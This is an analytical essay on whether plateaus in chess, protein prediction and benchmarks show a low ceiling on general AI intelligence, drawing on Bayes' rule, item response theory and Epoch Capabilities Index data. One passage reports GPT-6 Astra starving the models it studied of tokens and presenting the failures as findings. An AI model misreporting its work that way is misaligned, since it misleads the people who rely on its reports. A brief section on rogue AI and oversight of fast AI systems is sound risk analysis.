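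*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from how much AI already helps its developers. It measures AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, which is below the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues say the figure has been rising.

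### Slower growth and a ceiling

Even if r is below 1, AI does not necessarily have a ceiling. Under the growth equation with Stockfish's fitted exponents, if AI does all the research and efficiency starts out growing at a continuous rate of 50% a year, the growth rate halves after about 24 years. By then efficiency has risen about 3,800-fold, compared with nearly 150,000-fold if growth had stayed at 50%. Efficiency then continues to rise without limit, though its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

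Efficiency continues to improve even when each doubling of effort brings only 0.83 of a doubling in efficiency, because the AI researchers keep working between improvements. Their total effort therefore grows even if their number stays the same.

A ceiling requires an extra term in the equation that brings growth to zero at a particular level. Over a short period, the equations with and without this term can produce nearly identical curves. Telling them apart would require adding a lot more effort or computing power and seeing whether it still helped, as Andy Jones could do in Hex.

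Rising costs can also stop progress well below any ceiling. Thompson and colleagues warn that if computing power stops getting cheaper, using exponentially more of it will cost exponentially more. At the historical rate of improvement, a chess team would then have to pay about 14,000 times as much to gain another 1,000 rating points. If the team gave up, its rating would plateau even though better play was still possible.

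An r above 1 would not rule out a ceiling either, because r concerns how efficiently a program can do something. A chess program could become twice as efficient every year forever and never play better than perfectly. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility in AI as a whole, where the efficiency of algorithms could keep accelerating while a hard ceiling stopped the systems from becoming more capable.

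## The argument from narrow plateaus to a low general ceiling

AI could keep getting more efficient and still reach a point where it stops becoming more capable. Some people think the plateaus in chess and other narrow tasks already show roughly where that point is. They seldom spell out their reasoning, but it has to go something like this:

1. Narrow programs pass the best humans and then plateau.
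2. The plateaus reflect a limit on what intelligence can do.
3. The real-world tasks that matter most resemble the ones on which programs have plateaued.
4. So general intelligence reaches its limit not far above the human level.

The first premise is true enough. Stockfish has gained rating points more slowly since 2022, and the organisers of CASP saw signs of a plateau in 2024. New methods have ended some plateaus, but a defender of the argument can reply that every curve flattens eventually. Most of the dispute is about the second and third premises. The argument also has a logical gap, because its conclusion places the limit "not far above the human level" but none of its premises establishes how high the limit is.

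### Limits in the space of possible minds

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) discusses obstacles to an intelligence explosion that the philosopher David Chalmers had listed two years earlier. One is a limit in "intelligence space", the range of all possible minds. If people are already near the top of that range, no program could think much better than they do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises Walsh's similar suggestion that a fundamental physical bound might make it hard to be much smarter than humans. Walsh also criticised believers in an intelligence explosion for treating the human level as a special threshold, a criticism that applies equally to anyone who puts the ceiling just above that level.

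A limit of this kind is possible, but the plateaus are weak evidence for it. In the best-documented cases, much of the flattening comes from causes specific to each domain, such as draws in chess, a shortage of difficult single proteins, or chaos in the atmosphere. A defender of the second premise has to explain why one shared limit underlies such different causes.

Evolution might give a reason to expect a low ceiling. If greater intelligence were possible and useful, natural selection should have favoured it, so perhaps brains stopped improving where the benefits ran out. A commenter on *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* describes the usual reply, that brains face diminishing returns because they compete with the body's other needs, a problem machines probably don't share. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, adds in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that evolution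 shaped our brains for tasks such as making simple tools and handling complicated social lives. It did not select people for running research programmes, so there is little reason to expect them to be close to the best possible at it.

Intelligence has an upper bound under at least one definition, because AIXI, which no computer can run, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Hutter compares this to a world that consists only of chess, where programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

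That leaves open how far below the bound people are. Hutter doubts that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals but "cannot rule it out". He sees no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale even for biological minds, let alone for software. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and people are more intelligent than dogs, and he thinks it plausible that the sequence continues.

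Someone can observe diminishing returns accurately and still be wrong about how much more capability is possible. The essayist Gwern illustrates this with a fable in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Two roundworms, each with 302 neurons, discuss whether any creature could be far more capable than a worm. The sceptic says that mazes get exponentially harder as they grow, that additional neurons would be worth less and less, and that a compost heap could never feed an animal with millions of them. Each point sounds sensible to a worm, but the conclusion is false. The fable can't show that people are in the worms' position.

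### The argument from hard problems

The worm's reasoning parodies a real argument based on computational complexity, the study of how much more work a problem takes as it gets bigger. As Gwern's essay recounts, the writer Ramez Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then handle twice the difficulty, so it could design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are. That mind would have only about 70% of the AI's own intelligence, and each generation would be worse than the last. Gwern replies that this can't be literally true, because the AI could produce an equally intelligent mind by copying its own files.

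Gwern then sets out a more careful version of the argument. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to classes of problem that become intractable as they grow. Any agent can therefore solve only small cases, and the best agent will solve cases only slightly larger than its rivals can. Solving slightly larger cases brings slightly greater rewards, which have small long-term consequences, so an AI that surpassed everyone would change very little.

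The proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but an approximate answer, or a method that works in most cases, is often enough. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, and the number of possible routes grows explosively as cities are added. Researchers have found the exact answer for a case with 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.05% of the best possible length for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that is bad at finding its way. Gwern notes that some of the supposed barriers also rest on conjectures that may be false.

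The inference from "small cases only" to "slightly larger cases" depends on how fast the difficulty grows. If the work doubles with each additional item, a computer a million times as powerful can handle only about 20 more items. If the work grows with the square of the size, the same computer can handle cases a thousand times as large. Naam's own example assumed the second kind of growth, which would let a much more powerful computer handle far larger cases.

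Animals also show that diminishing returns can have large consequences. Gwern lists 250,000 neurons for a fly and 71 million for a mouse, but few people would call the mouse 284 times as intelligent. A human has 86 billion, about 113 times as many as a cat, and humans have taken over most of the planet, even if each extra neuron added less intelligence than the one before.

The complexity argument is more persuasive for chaotic systems, where a large increase in computing power may extend a forecast only slightly and no clever approximation avoids the problem.

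### Whether important tasks resemble chess

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that returns to intelligence are limited, largely because of chaos. Running a company or a country involves so many people over so many years that the results become unpredictable. Beyond some point, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, which anyone of moderate ability can apply. They therefore expect AI engineers to outclass human ones, but AI chief executives to have a much smaller advantage or none.

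As evidence, they cite average scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, grouped by later occupation:

| Occupation | Score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
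| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |

Leaders earn more than doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

The same figures can support a different reading. Chief executives of larger companies tend to score higher, so either ability helps with bigger jobs or boards think it does. More importantly, the table covers only the human range. No board can hire someone ten standard deviations above the mean, so the data can't show what such a person would be worth.

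Unpredictability also limits planning less than it limits prediction. A rider can steer a bicycle to the end of the street by making small corrections, even though nobody could predict where it would be after a minute without a rider. In Freeman Dyson's paraphrase, which Gwern quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann said that we shall predict stable processes and that "we shall control" unstable ones. A planner who sees slightly further ahead than a rival and revises the plan every week may not need to foresee the next decade. One reader of Barak and Edelman objected that an AI would need to find only one area where deep strategy gives an advantage, whereas their title implies that there are none.

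In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that in forecasting and persuasion, AI will not meaningfully outperform people working with AI. They think skilled humans may already be close to the irreducible error in these tasks.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from May 2026, argues that this is already proving false. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median public forecaster and were about 20% behind superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. On the institute's trend line, the models match superforecasters by mid-2027. The reply also cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponent, was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time.

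Neither result settles the matter. We would expect AI to match superforecasters whether or not they are near the limit. It will be more informative to see whether accuracy then flattens just above their level or keeps improving. The debate experiment compared GPT-4 with people, whereas the prediction was about people who have AI to help them. But the reply does give a good reason to be cautious about declaring any error irreducible, since protein prediction also seemed stuck until AlphaFold.

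AI can also practice games more quickly and safely than most important work. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which needed only hours of practice against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. Both improved through practice, but mistakes on a road can kill people, so developers could expand the cars' practice only slowly. New drugs and economic policies also require trials on real people. These constraints are a good reason to expect slower progress outside games, but they don't imply that the eventual level will be lower.

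Feedback is a related difficulty. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, and that performance may plateau where answers can't be checked. Barak and Edelman add that an AI learns little from a long task if it rarely reaches the end. If each step had a 5% chance of a dead end, for example, the AI would complete a 100-step task about once in 170 attempts. Plateaus from either cause would be method ceilings, and better ways of judging partial progress could end them.

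Outside the rules of a game, an agent also has many more options. The Alignment Forum entry *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if people can't search all the best strategies, because there are too many and they follow no simple pattern, and if the known rules don't let us say for certain that some goal is out of reach. It ranks several examples from least to most rich: abstract noughts and crosses, abstract chess and Go, noughts and crosses in the real world, the human brain, the internet, and the world as a whole. A physical game of noughts and crosses ranks above abstract Go because the players can do things the rules don't mention, such as distracting or bribing each other.

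If most real domains are rich, we can't infer from a plateau inside a game's rules how much an agent could achieve without those rules. Richness is therefore a good argument against confidence in a low ceiling. It is only a weak argument for a high one, because being unable to rule out a strategy gives us little reason to think it exists.

The third premise therefore fails in both directions. Long-range prediction may offer less room for improvement than chess, while tasks that allow invention or changes to the problem may offer much more.

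### How far is "not far"?

Suppose the second and third premises were true anyway. The plateau in chess is hundreds of rating points above the best human, who might score about 1% against a top engine. If governing, research and business resembled chess in this way, people would almost never win a contest against AI. The premises would then support a ceiling well above human ability, at least as measured by who wins.

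"Well above" and "slightly above" can also describe the same gap on different scales. Hutter imagines measuring chess intelligence, I, from 0 to 1, with perfect play at 1. A program that improves from 0.99 to 0.999 has gained less than 1%. If we measure 1/(1 − I) instead, it has gone from 100 to 1,000, and perfect play is infinitely far away. Hutter finds the original scale more natural because perfect play doesn't seem infinitely more intelligent than very good play. He also warns that in a society of agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which ones survive.

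A claim that the ceiling is "not far above humans" means little until someone states what it implies. It could mean that no AI will ever score much higher than humans on a particular test, or that no AI will ever gain much power over people. The first could be true even if the second is false.

### Evidence that we would expect either way

Even if the plateaus don't prove that the ceiling is low, they might make it more likely. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much. Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability that general intelligence has a low ceiling. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the ceiling is low, they are 95% sure that superhuman game programs will plateau. If it is high, they are still 90% sure, because draws, rising costs and perfect play flatten rating curves however intelligent a mind can be. Once they see a plateau, the probability of a low ceiling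 becomes

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31

The plateau raises the probability of a low general ceiling from 30% to 31%. A plateau was almost as likely if the ceiling was high (0.90) as if it was low (0.95), so seeing one multiplies the odds of a low ceiling by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

A continued rise in the curve would have been stronger evidence. It had a probability of 5% if the ceiling is low and 10% if the ceiling is high, so observing it would have cut the probability of a low ceiling from 30% to about 18%.

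Each additional plateau has a likelihood ratio even closer to 1 than the first, because the plateaus are not independent. Chess and Go programs share methods, and protein and weather models both depend on imperfect data. Someone who has seen draws flatten one rating list should expect the same on the next, whatever they believe about intelligence. If the plateaus were independent and each had the same likelihoods, ten would raise the probability of a low general ceiling to 42%, and 42 would raise it to 80%.

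How people choose tests weakens the evidence further. A commenter on *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* observes that nobody bothers to publish a test that AI systems already pass, and that every gain on a fixed test leaves less room for further gains. The commenter thinks the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. If so, a plateau on such a test has a likelihood ratio of almost 1, which makes it very weak evidence for a low ceiling.

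The likelihoods are invented and could be wrong. Someone who thinks a plateau is only 50% likely under a high ceiling would raise their credence in a low ceiling from 30% to 45%. But they would have to explain why, half the time, none of the ordinary causes of a flat curve would affect a program with plenty of room to become more intelligent.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side in the wider debate write down its assumptions about the returns to intelligence and say which of them history has ruled out. This would help here too, because in a 2018 Princeton CITP essay Ed Felten treated the steady rise in chess ratings as a sign of diminishing returns, and people now treat the slower rise the same way. If steady and slow progress both support a low ceiling, people who argue for one should say what chess record would have counted against it.

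### Easy victories over humans

Some people make the opposite inference. They conclude that humans must be near the bottom of a very long scale of general intelligence, because chess programs went from beginner level to far beyond the world champion.

Newman's comparison of chess with multiplication shows what is wrong with this argument. In one second, a cheap smartphone's processor can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers than a person could in a lifetime, using about as much energy as 0.00003 grams of fat contains. A person would need weeks to multiply one pair. Yet multiplication isn't very hard. It takes a few million tiny steps, and people use an enormous brain to work through them one digit at a time.

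The size of a computer's victory therefore depends partly on how badly the human brain suits the task. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips to beat Garry Kasparov, and it won two games to one, with three draws. Even today's engines can't do a grandmaster's lifetime of work in a second. The margin of victory doesn't measure general headroom, because if it did, multiplication would show far more headroom than chess.

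Selection affects victories as well as plateaus. Newman notes that easily measured tasks tend to be easier to automate. The famous wins come from tasks with clear rules and scores, where machines have the greatest advantage. Raising children and running a company are harder to score, so a list of famous wins will leave out the tasks on which humans might be closest to the limit.

Bayes' rule gives a similar answer in this direction. Suppose an easy victory over humans in chess is 90% likely if the general ceiling is high and 85% likely if it is low, since fast, accurate search would be enough to win either way. The victory would then lower the probability of a low ceiling from 30% to 29%.

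Victories in narrow domains refute the strong claim that humans are at the limit of every task, and they weaken any argument that treats human performance as a natural stopping point. Newman goes further and doubts that people are "the ultimate at anything", including research. But the reasons for that doubt come from how evolution works and what machines can be made of, so they don't depend on these victories.

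### What a ceiling on quality would leave open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a superintelligence might surpass people. It might think faster, consist of many minds working together, or think better. A low ceiling would limit only the third, and Barak and Edelman, who discuss Bostrom's division, suspect that enough minds working fast enough may produce better thinking anyway.

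A mind that thinks exactly as well as a person, but 50 times as fast, does a year's thinking in about a week. How much this helps depends on what else the work requires. If a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of experiments, thinking 100 times faster shortens it to just over four years, so the whole project goes only about two and a half times as fast.

Ord makes a similar point about AI research. An AI might redesign the simple software around a language model in seconds, but developing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Hutter adds that there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of information by thinking about it longer.

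A ceiling on ability would not limit the number of AI systems. Gwern notes that training a Go champion takes more than 15 years and a pool of millions of children, while copying AlphaZero takes another computer. *AI is not normal technology* gives the example of a million copies of von Neumann working together at machine speed. No human organisation has ever had such a staff, even though no single copy would exceed the best human mind.

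Copies are most useful when they can divide up the work, and add less when they all face the same decision, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand copies of KataGo could vote on every move and still lose to the ring attack. Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is.

History suggests that a society can achieve far more without better brains. Barak and Edelman credit the scientific revolution with growing the economy roughly 10,000-fold, even though people still had the brains of hunter-gatherers. Newton went further than Archimedes mainly because he had more earlier work to build on. Barak and Edelman use this history to argue that one brilliant AI need not dominate everyone else. It is also a good argument against inferring a ceiling on achievement from a ceiling on individual minds.

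Felten gives a counterexample in the Princeton CITP essay. Computing power increased about ten-billion-fold over several decades, but he thinks this has not fundamentally changed human existence, because turning computing power into things people value, such as health, brings sharply diminishing returns. Abundant machine thinking might have similarly limited effects if something else, such as clinical trials or political agreement, is in short supply.

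**Small advantages that accumulate.** Suppose a ceiling allowed AI to make the better choice only 55% of the time against a human rival. If all choices count equally and luck is independent from one to the next, the AI's chance of coming out ahead grows with the number of choices:

| Number of choices | Chance that the AI wins the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

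In Gwern's chess example, an engine that wins 94% of its games against Carlsen would win about 99.8% of five-game matches (ignoring draws). Small advantages can also multiply. If a result depends on five steps in a row and an AI does each 10% better, the result is about 61% better.

The accumulation argument works only when rivals meet many times and no single event decides everything. Four years of good decisions may not save a company from one bank failure. Luck can also persist in chaotic settings, because a company that starts with a lucky success has more money for its next attempt. The argument is therefore strong for trading, logistics and engineering, where organisations make thousands of similar decisions, and weaker for wars and revolutions.

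### What this means for arguments about AI risk

Some arguments about AI risk assume an AI that can predict people almost perfectly, or find a winning plan from any starting position. A low ceiling would defeat those arguments, and even a high one might. Ord criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. Progress could stop much earlier because of gaps in the training data or weaknesses in the AI that started the process. An AI that needed the energy of many stars would also have to wait a very long time, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars.

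If the ceiling is low, AI might stop at the level *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes, with a modest advantage over humans in almost all economically important tasks. That would still be an enormous change if the systems were fast, cheap and numerous.

Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest would be between an AI with its own long-term goals and people who use AI tools for short-term tasks. If AI can't plan much better than humans over the long term, the rogue AI may have no decisive advantage. People could use their tools to write software with mathematical proofs of security, for example, which would also protect against human attackers. This is a serious reason for optimism, and a low ceiling would strengthen it. But the argument also assumes that the defenders have comparable computing power and can act in time, and a limit on how well an AI can plan wouldn't guarantee either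 condition.

Other dangers hardly depend on how high the ceiling is. *AI is not normal technology* considers engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk, because an AI would only have to help more people do what some experts can already do. A plateau just above human level, or even slightly below it, would not prevent that.

People who worry about AI should be equally careful with the chess record. Stockfish's superiority doesn't show that an AI could outwit humanity in a conflict, any more than the plateau shows that it couldn't. Leela's wins at rook odds are somewhat more relevant, since they show skill overcoming a material disadvantage, but those games had fixed rules that both sides accepted.

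A low ceiling would help people oversee AI systems. Hutter suggests that if intelligence has an upper bound and humans are not too far below it, people could record a society of fast AI systems, play it back in slow motion and understand what was happening. But 10,000 copies of an AI system, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would produce a million person-years of thought every year, so people would need other machines to choose which parts to review.

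## Looking for a ceiling across many tasks

We would have a sign of a low ceiling on general intelligence if progress stalled together on unrelated tasks known to have room for improvement, and stayed stalled despite new methods and far more computing power.

Each condition excludes an ordinary explanation for a plateau. If a better result is known to be possible, a task ceiling doesn't explain the plateau. Trying new methods guards against a method ceiling, and adding computing power covers the case in which progress only came to require more of it. The tasks have to be unrelated because progress can level off for largely separate reasons in different tasks, such as draws in chess and chaos in weather forecasting.

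No single curve can meet all these conditions. Suppose Go programs stopped improving well short of perfect play, despite three new designs and a thousandfold increase in computing power. The cause could still be something peculiar to Go. Before attributing the plateau to a limit on intelligence in general, we would want to see similar plateaus in chip design, translation and mathematics.

Progress could stall on every task at once even without a ceiling on general intelligence. Developers now test one general model on hundreds of tasks, so anything that holds back the model holds back its results on all of them. The leading models are also similar in design and training, so they could all share a method ceiling.

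### Putting many tests on one scale

Looking for a general stall requires a measure that keeps working for years, and single tests rarely do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the most difficult tests available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on it within a year. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Its successors can't show much improvement on any of the three.

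Examiners have long had a way round this, called item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The slope, a, sets how sharply the chance rises around that point.

This is the Elo formula in different notation, with θ as the player's rating, b as the opponent's, and a equal to ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058. A question corresponds to an opponent whose rating never changes.

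Suppose an easy test has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 5, and both have a slope of 1. Five successive models, each two units more able than the last, would get these scores:

| Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 98% | 27% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 73% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 95% |

Ability rose by the same amount with each model. But scores on the easy test seem to stop improving after the third model, while scores on the hard test barely change until the third model and then rise sharply.

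In practice, researchers have to work backwards from the scores to estimate θ and b. The natural logarithm of a model's odds of answering correctly equals θ − b when the slope is 1. The second model's odds on the easy test are 0.88/0.12, which puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty. Its odds on the hard test put it 3 units below, so the hard test must be 5 units harder. If a later model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, it is 1 unit above that test and therefore 6 units above the easy one. Researchers can add an even harder test to the scale once some models have taken both it and an older test.

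Scores near the maximum are hard to convert into abilities, because a perfect score implies infinite ability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which puts 733 versions of AI models on one scale, counts any score above 99.5% as 99.5%. Mistakes in the answer key can also make a strong model look weaker than it is. If 2% of the easy test's answers were wrong, the model with an ability of 8 would score about 98% and look like a model with an ability of 4.

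### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues fitted this kind of formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They used each model's average score on a test because results for single questions are often unavailable. The research group Epoch AI uses the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates regularly. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

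Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in text before they answer. The best models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. At that slower pace, the record would now be about 146.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous high was 169, by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June, gave about 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The new score is at the very top of that interval, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point.

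So there was no general flattening up to November 2026. The earlier, slower pace was at least partly due to the training method, since the pace more than doubled when developers changed how they trained models.

If the index does slow down, a ceiling won't be the only suspect. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, and that better algorithms alone would have supplied about 0.3 of that if computing power had stayed fixed. A halt in the growth of computing power could therefore slow progress by nearly half on all the tests together. (The 0.3 is uncertain, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5.)

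A search for slowdowns over a few months would probably also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues had this problem with a detector they built for sudden accelerations. On artificial data in which the pace never changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

The scale also depends on a supply of tests that models can't yet pass. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving and getting harder to measure. But some tests are still hard for models. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced one that covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and materials science, and the best model scored 12%.

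### What the index cannot show

The index's zero is arbitrary, like Elo's, so a model with 174 points is not 16% more capable than one with 150. The index's unit is also arbitrary, since doubling every ability and difficulty and halving the slopes would leave all the predicted scores unchanged.

The spacing between models is also open to dispute because, as with Elo, the same progress can be a straight line or an exponential curve depending on the scale. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores for models with the length of the tasks the models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The two measures agreed closely, but a steady gain of 0.55 units a year in ability score corresponded to a 7.6-fold increase in task length each year.

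The ranking is more reliable. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simple item-response model, with the same slope for every task, to a separate collection of results from AI agents. Across 74 AI models, its ranking correlated at 0.84 with that of Epoch AI's index. This agreement supports the order of the models but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

A complete halt in general progress would show up on any scale, but a slowdown might show up on some scales and not others, so anyone who claims that progress is slowing has to defend their choice of scale.

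A single average can also hide a stall. If half the tests improved by 28 points a year and the other half not at all, the average would still rise by 14. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate scores for the two fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Lee also gave Astra an overall score of 166, three points below the figure in the November brief. At 14 points a year, that revision equals about two and a half months of progress.

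The choice of tests matters too. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though every model's answers stayed the same. They also think their collection of tests leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Finally, the index doesn't show how far away a ceiling might be. In Andy Jones's Hex experiments, ratings climbed steadily until they reached perfect play, with no earlier change in slope to indicate that the limit was near. The index also doesn't mark the level of human ability, so it can't show by itself whether models have reached the range where a low ceiling is supposed to be.

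### Work that is harder to grade

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against the standards Epoch AI sets for employees. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

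That was not enough for any task, since a person who submitted such work would have had to revise it. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

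A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, again, no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

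If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. But no model completed a task to an employee's standard in either round, so counting only finished tasks would miss Anthropic's improvement.

The zero result is partly due to how the tasks were selected. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If a test drops the tasks that models can already do, their results on it will stay at zero.

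Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, for example, while two good researchers may disagree about whether a research plan is useful.

Someone who believes in a low ceiling could argue that this gap is the evidence that matters. On this view, practice and search can improve performance a lot on verifiable tasks, as they do in chess, but open-ended tasks show how hard it is to increase real intelligence.

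But Epoch AI's employees meet the standard that the models miss, so the models' shortfall can't come from a limit above the human level. It fits better with the method ceiling that Ord expects where answers can't be checked. If models caught up with people on open-ended work and then stopped improving, that would be evidence for a low general ceiling, but on most of this work they haven't caught up yet.

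### General models on the specialists' ground

Once a model has surpassed people, we can no longer use human performance to see how much room for improvement remains. In some fields we can use specialist programs instead, because they are already far ahead of any person.

Zheng reports how well twelve general coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic predicted protein structures from the 2024 CASP contest. The agents had a time limit and couldn't use other neural networks, such as AlphaFold. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of known proteins and 24.1 when it couldn't.

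With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that closely resembled a known structure. When a search found no close match, they averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score. They were also poor at judging their own work. When an agent made two attempts, using standard physics-based scoring to pick the more accurate one was barely better than guessing.

These agents have plenty of room to improve, since AlphaFold 3 gets much better results from the same sequences. But their low scores don't suggest a general ceiling, because an agent allowed to run AlphaFold could have matched its results immediately.

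Tools cause the same difficulty in chess. A general model that can run Stockfish plays as well as Stockfish, so its score doesn't measure its own chess ability. Without an engine, a model lacks the deep search that specialists rely on and that even Leela needs to avoid mistakes. If general models then played worse than the best engines, lack of search would be a more likely reason than a limit on intelligence.

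Stockfish is also still improving, so matching the engine of 2024 would leave a general model behind the engine of 2026.

General models have improved very quickly at a game without such a long history of specialist engines. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. That win rate can rise only a little further, so testers will need the harder settings to see much more progress.

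### A test that could find a ceiling

Item response theory makes the idea of a general ceiling more precise. Suppose no system could ever exceed an ability of 6 on the scale in the example above. Scores would stall at 99.8% on the easy test, at 73% on the hard one and at about 5% on a test with a difficulty of 9. All three scores correspond to the same ability.

Other causes would produce different patterns. A method ceiling would make different kinds of systems stall at different abilities. Faulty answer keys or irreducible error would make the apparent limit vary from test to test. If several unlike systems stalled at the same ability θ on unrelated tests, a general ceiling would be much harder to dismiss.

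The tests should use tasks whose best possible result can be calculated. Small Hex boards qualify, as do Husna and Müller's solved Go endgames. Testers would need to generate new positions each time so that no system could have memorised the answers. They would also need to limit computing time, because a capable agent might otherwise write an exact solver and use it to find the answers.

Suppose a program for an optimisation problem plans a delivery route of 105 km, and a mathematician has proved that no route can be shorter than 100 km. Later versions can then save at most 5 km. If they find routes of 102.5 km and 101.25 km, the excess over the bound halves each time. But dividing the bound by each route's length gives efficiencies of 95.2%, 97.6% and 98.8%, which look like a plateau.

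A proved lower bound may be shorter than any possible route, so if progress stopped at 101.25 km, that could be the shortest route. Testers should therefore pick cases where the best known answer is very close to the bound, as it is for the world tour instance of the travelling salesman problem.

Such a test would need perhaps ten tasks with little in common, and at least two kinds of system built on different principles. Each system should be tested with amounts of computing power that vary widely, say by a factor of a thousand. The organisers should define a stall beforehand, because without a definition somebody will always find a flat stretch among so many curves.

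A joint stall under these conditions would be far stronger evidence of a low ceiling than a plateau in chess, which raised the probability of one only from 30% to 31% in the earlier invented example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a joint stall were 50% likely under a low ceiling and 2% likely under a high one. It would then raise the probability from 30% to about 91%. The 2% figure depends on the organisers having excluded the ordinary causes of a stall, above all a weakness that all the systems share.

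These tasks all have checkable answers, so the test would miss the open-ended work on which general models are weakest. To cover that work, testers could ask people to compare pairs of research plans without knowing who wrote them, then turn the preferences into ratings. Ratings have no fixed maximum, but the judges may be unable to tell an excellent plan from an even better one, in which case the curve would flatten at the limit of the judges' ability.

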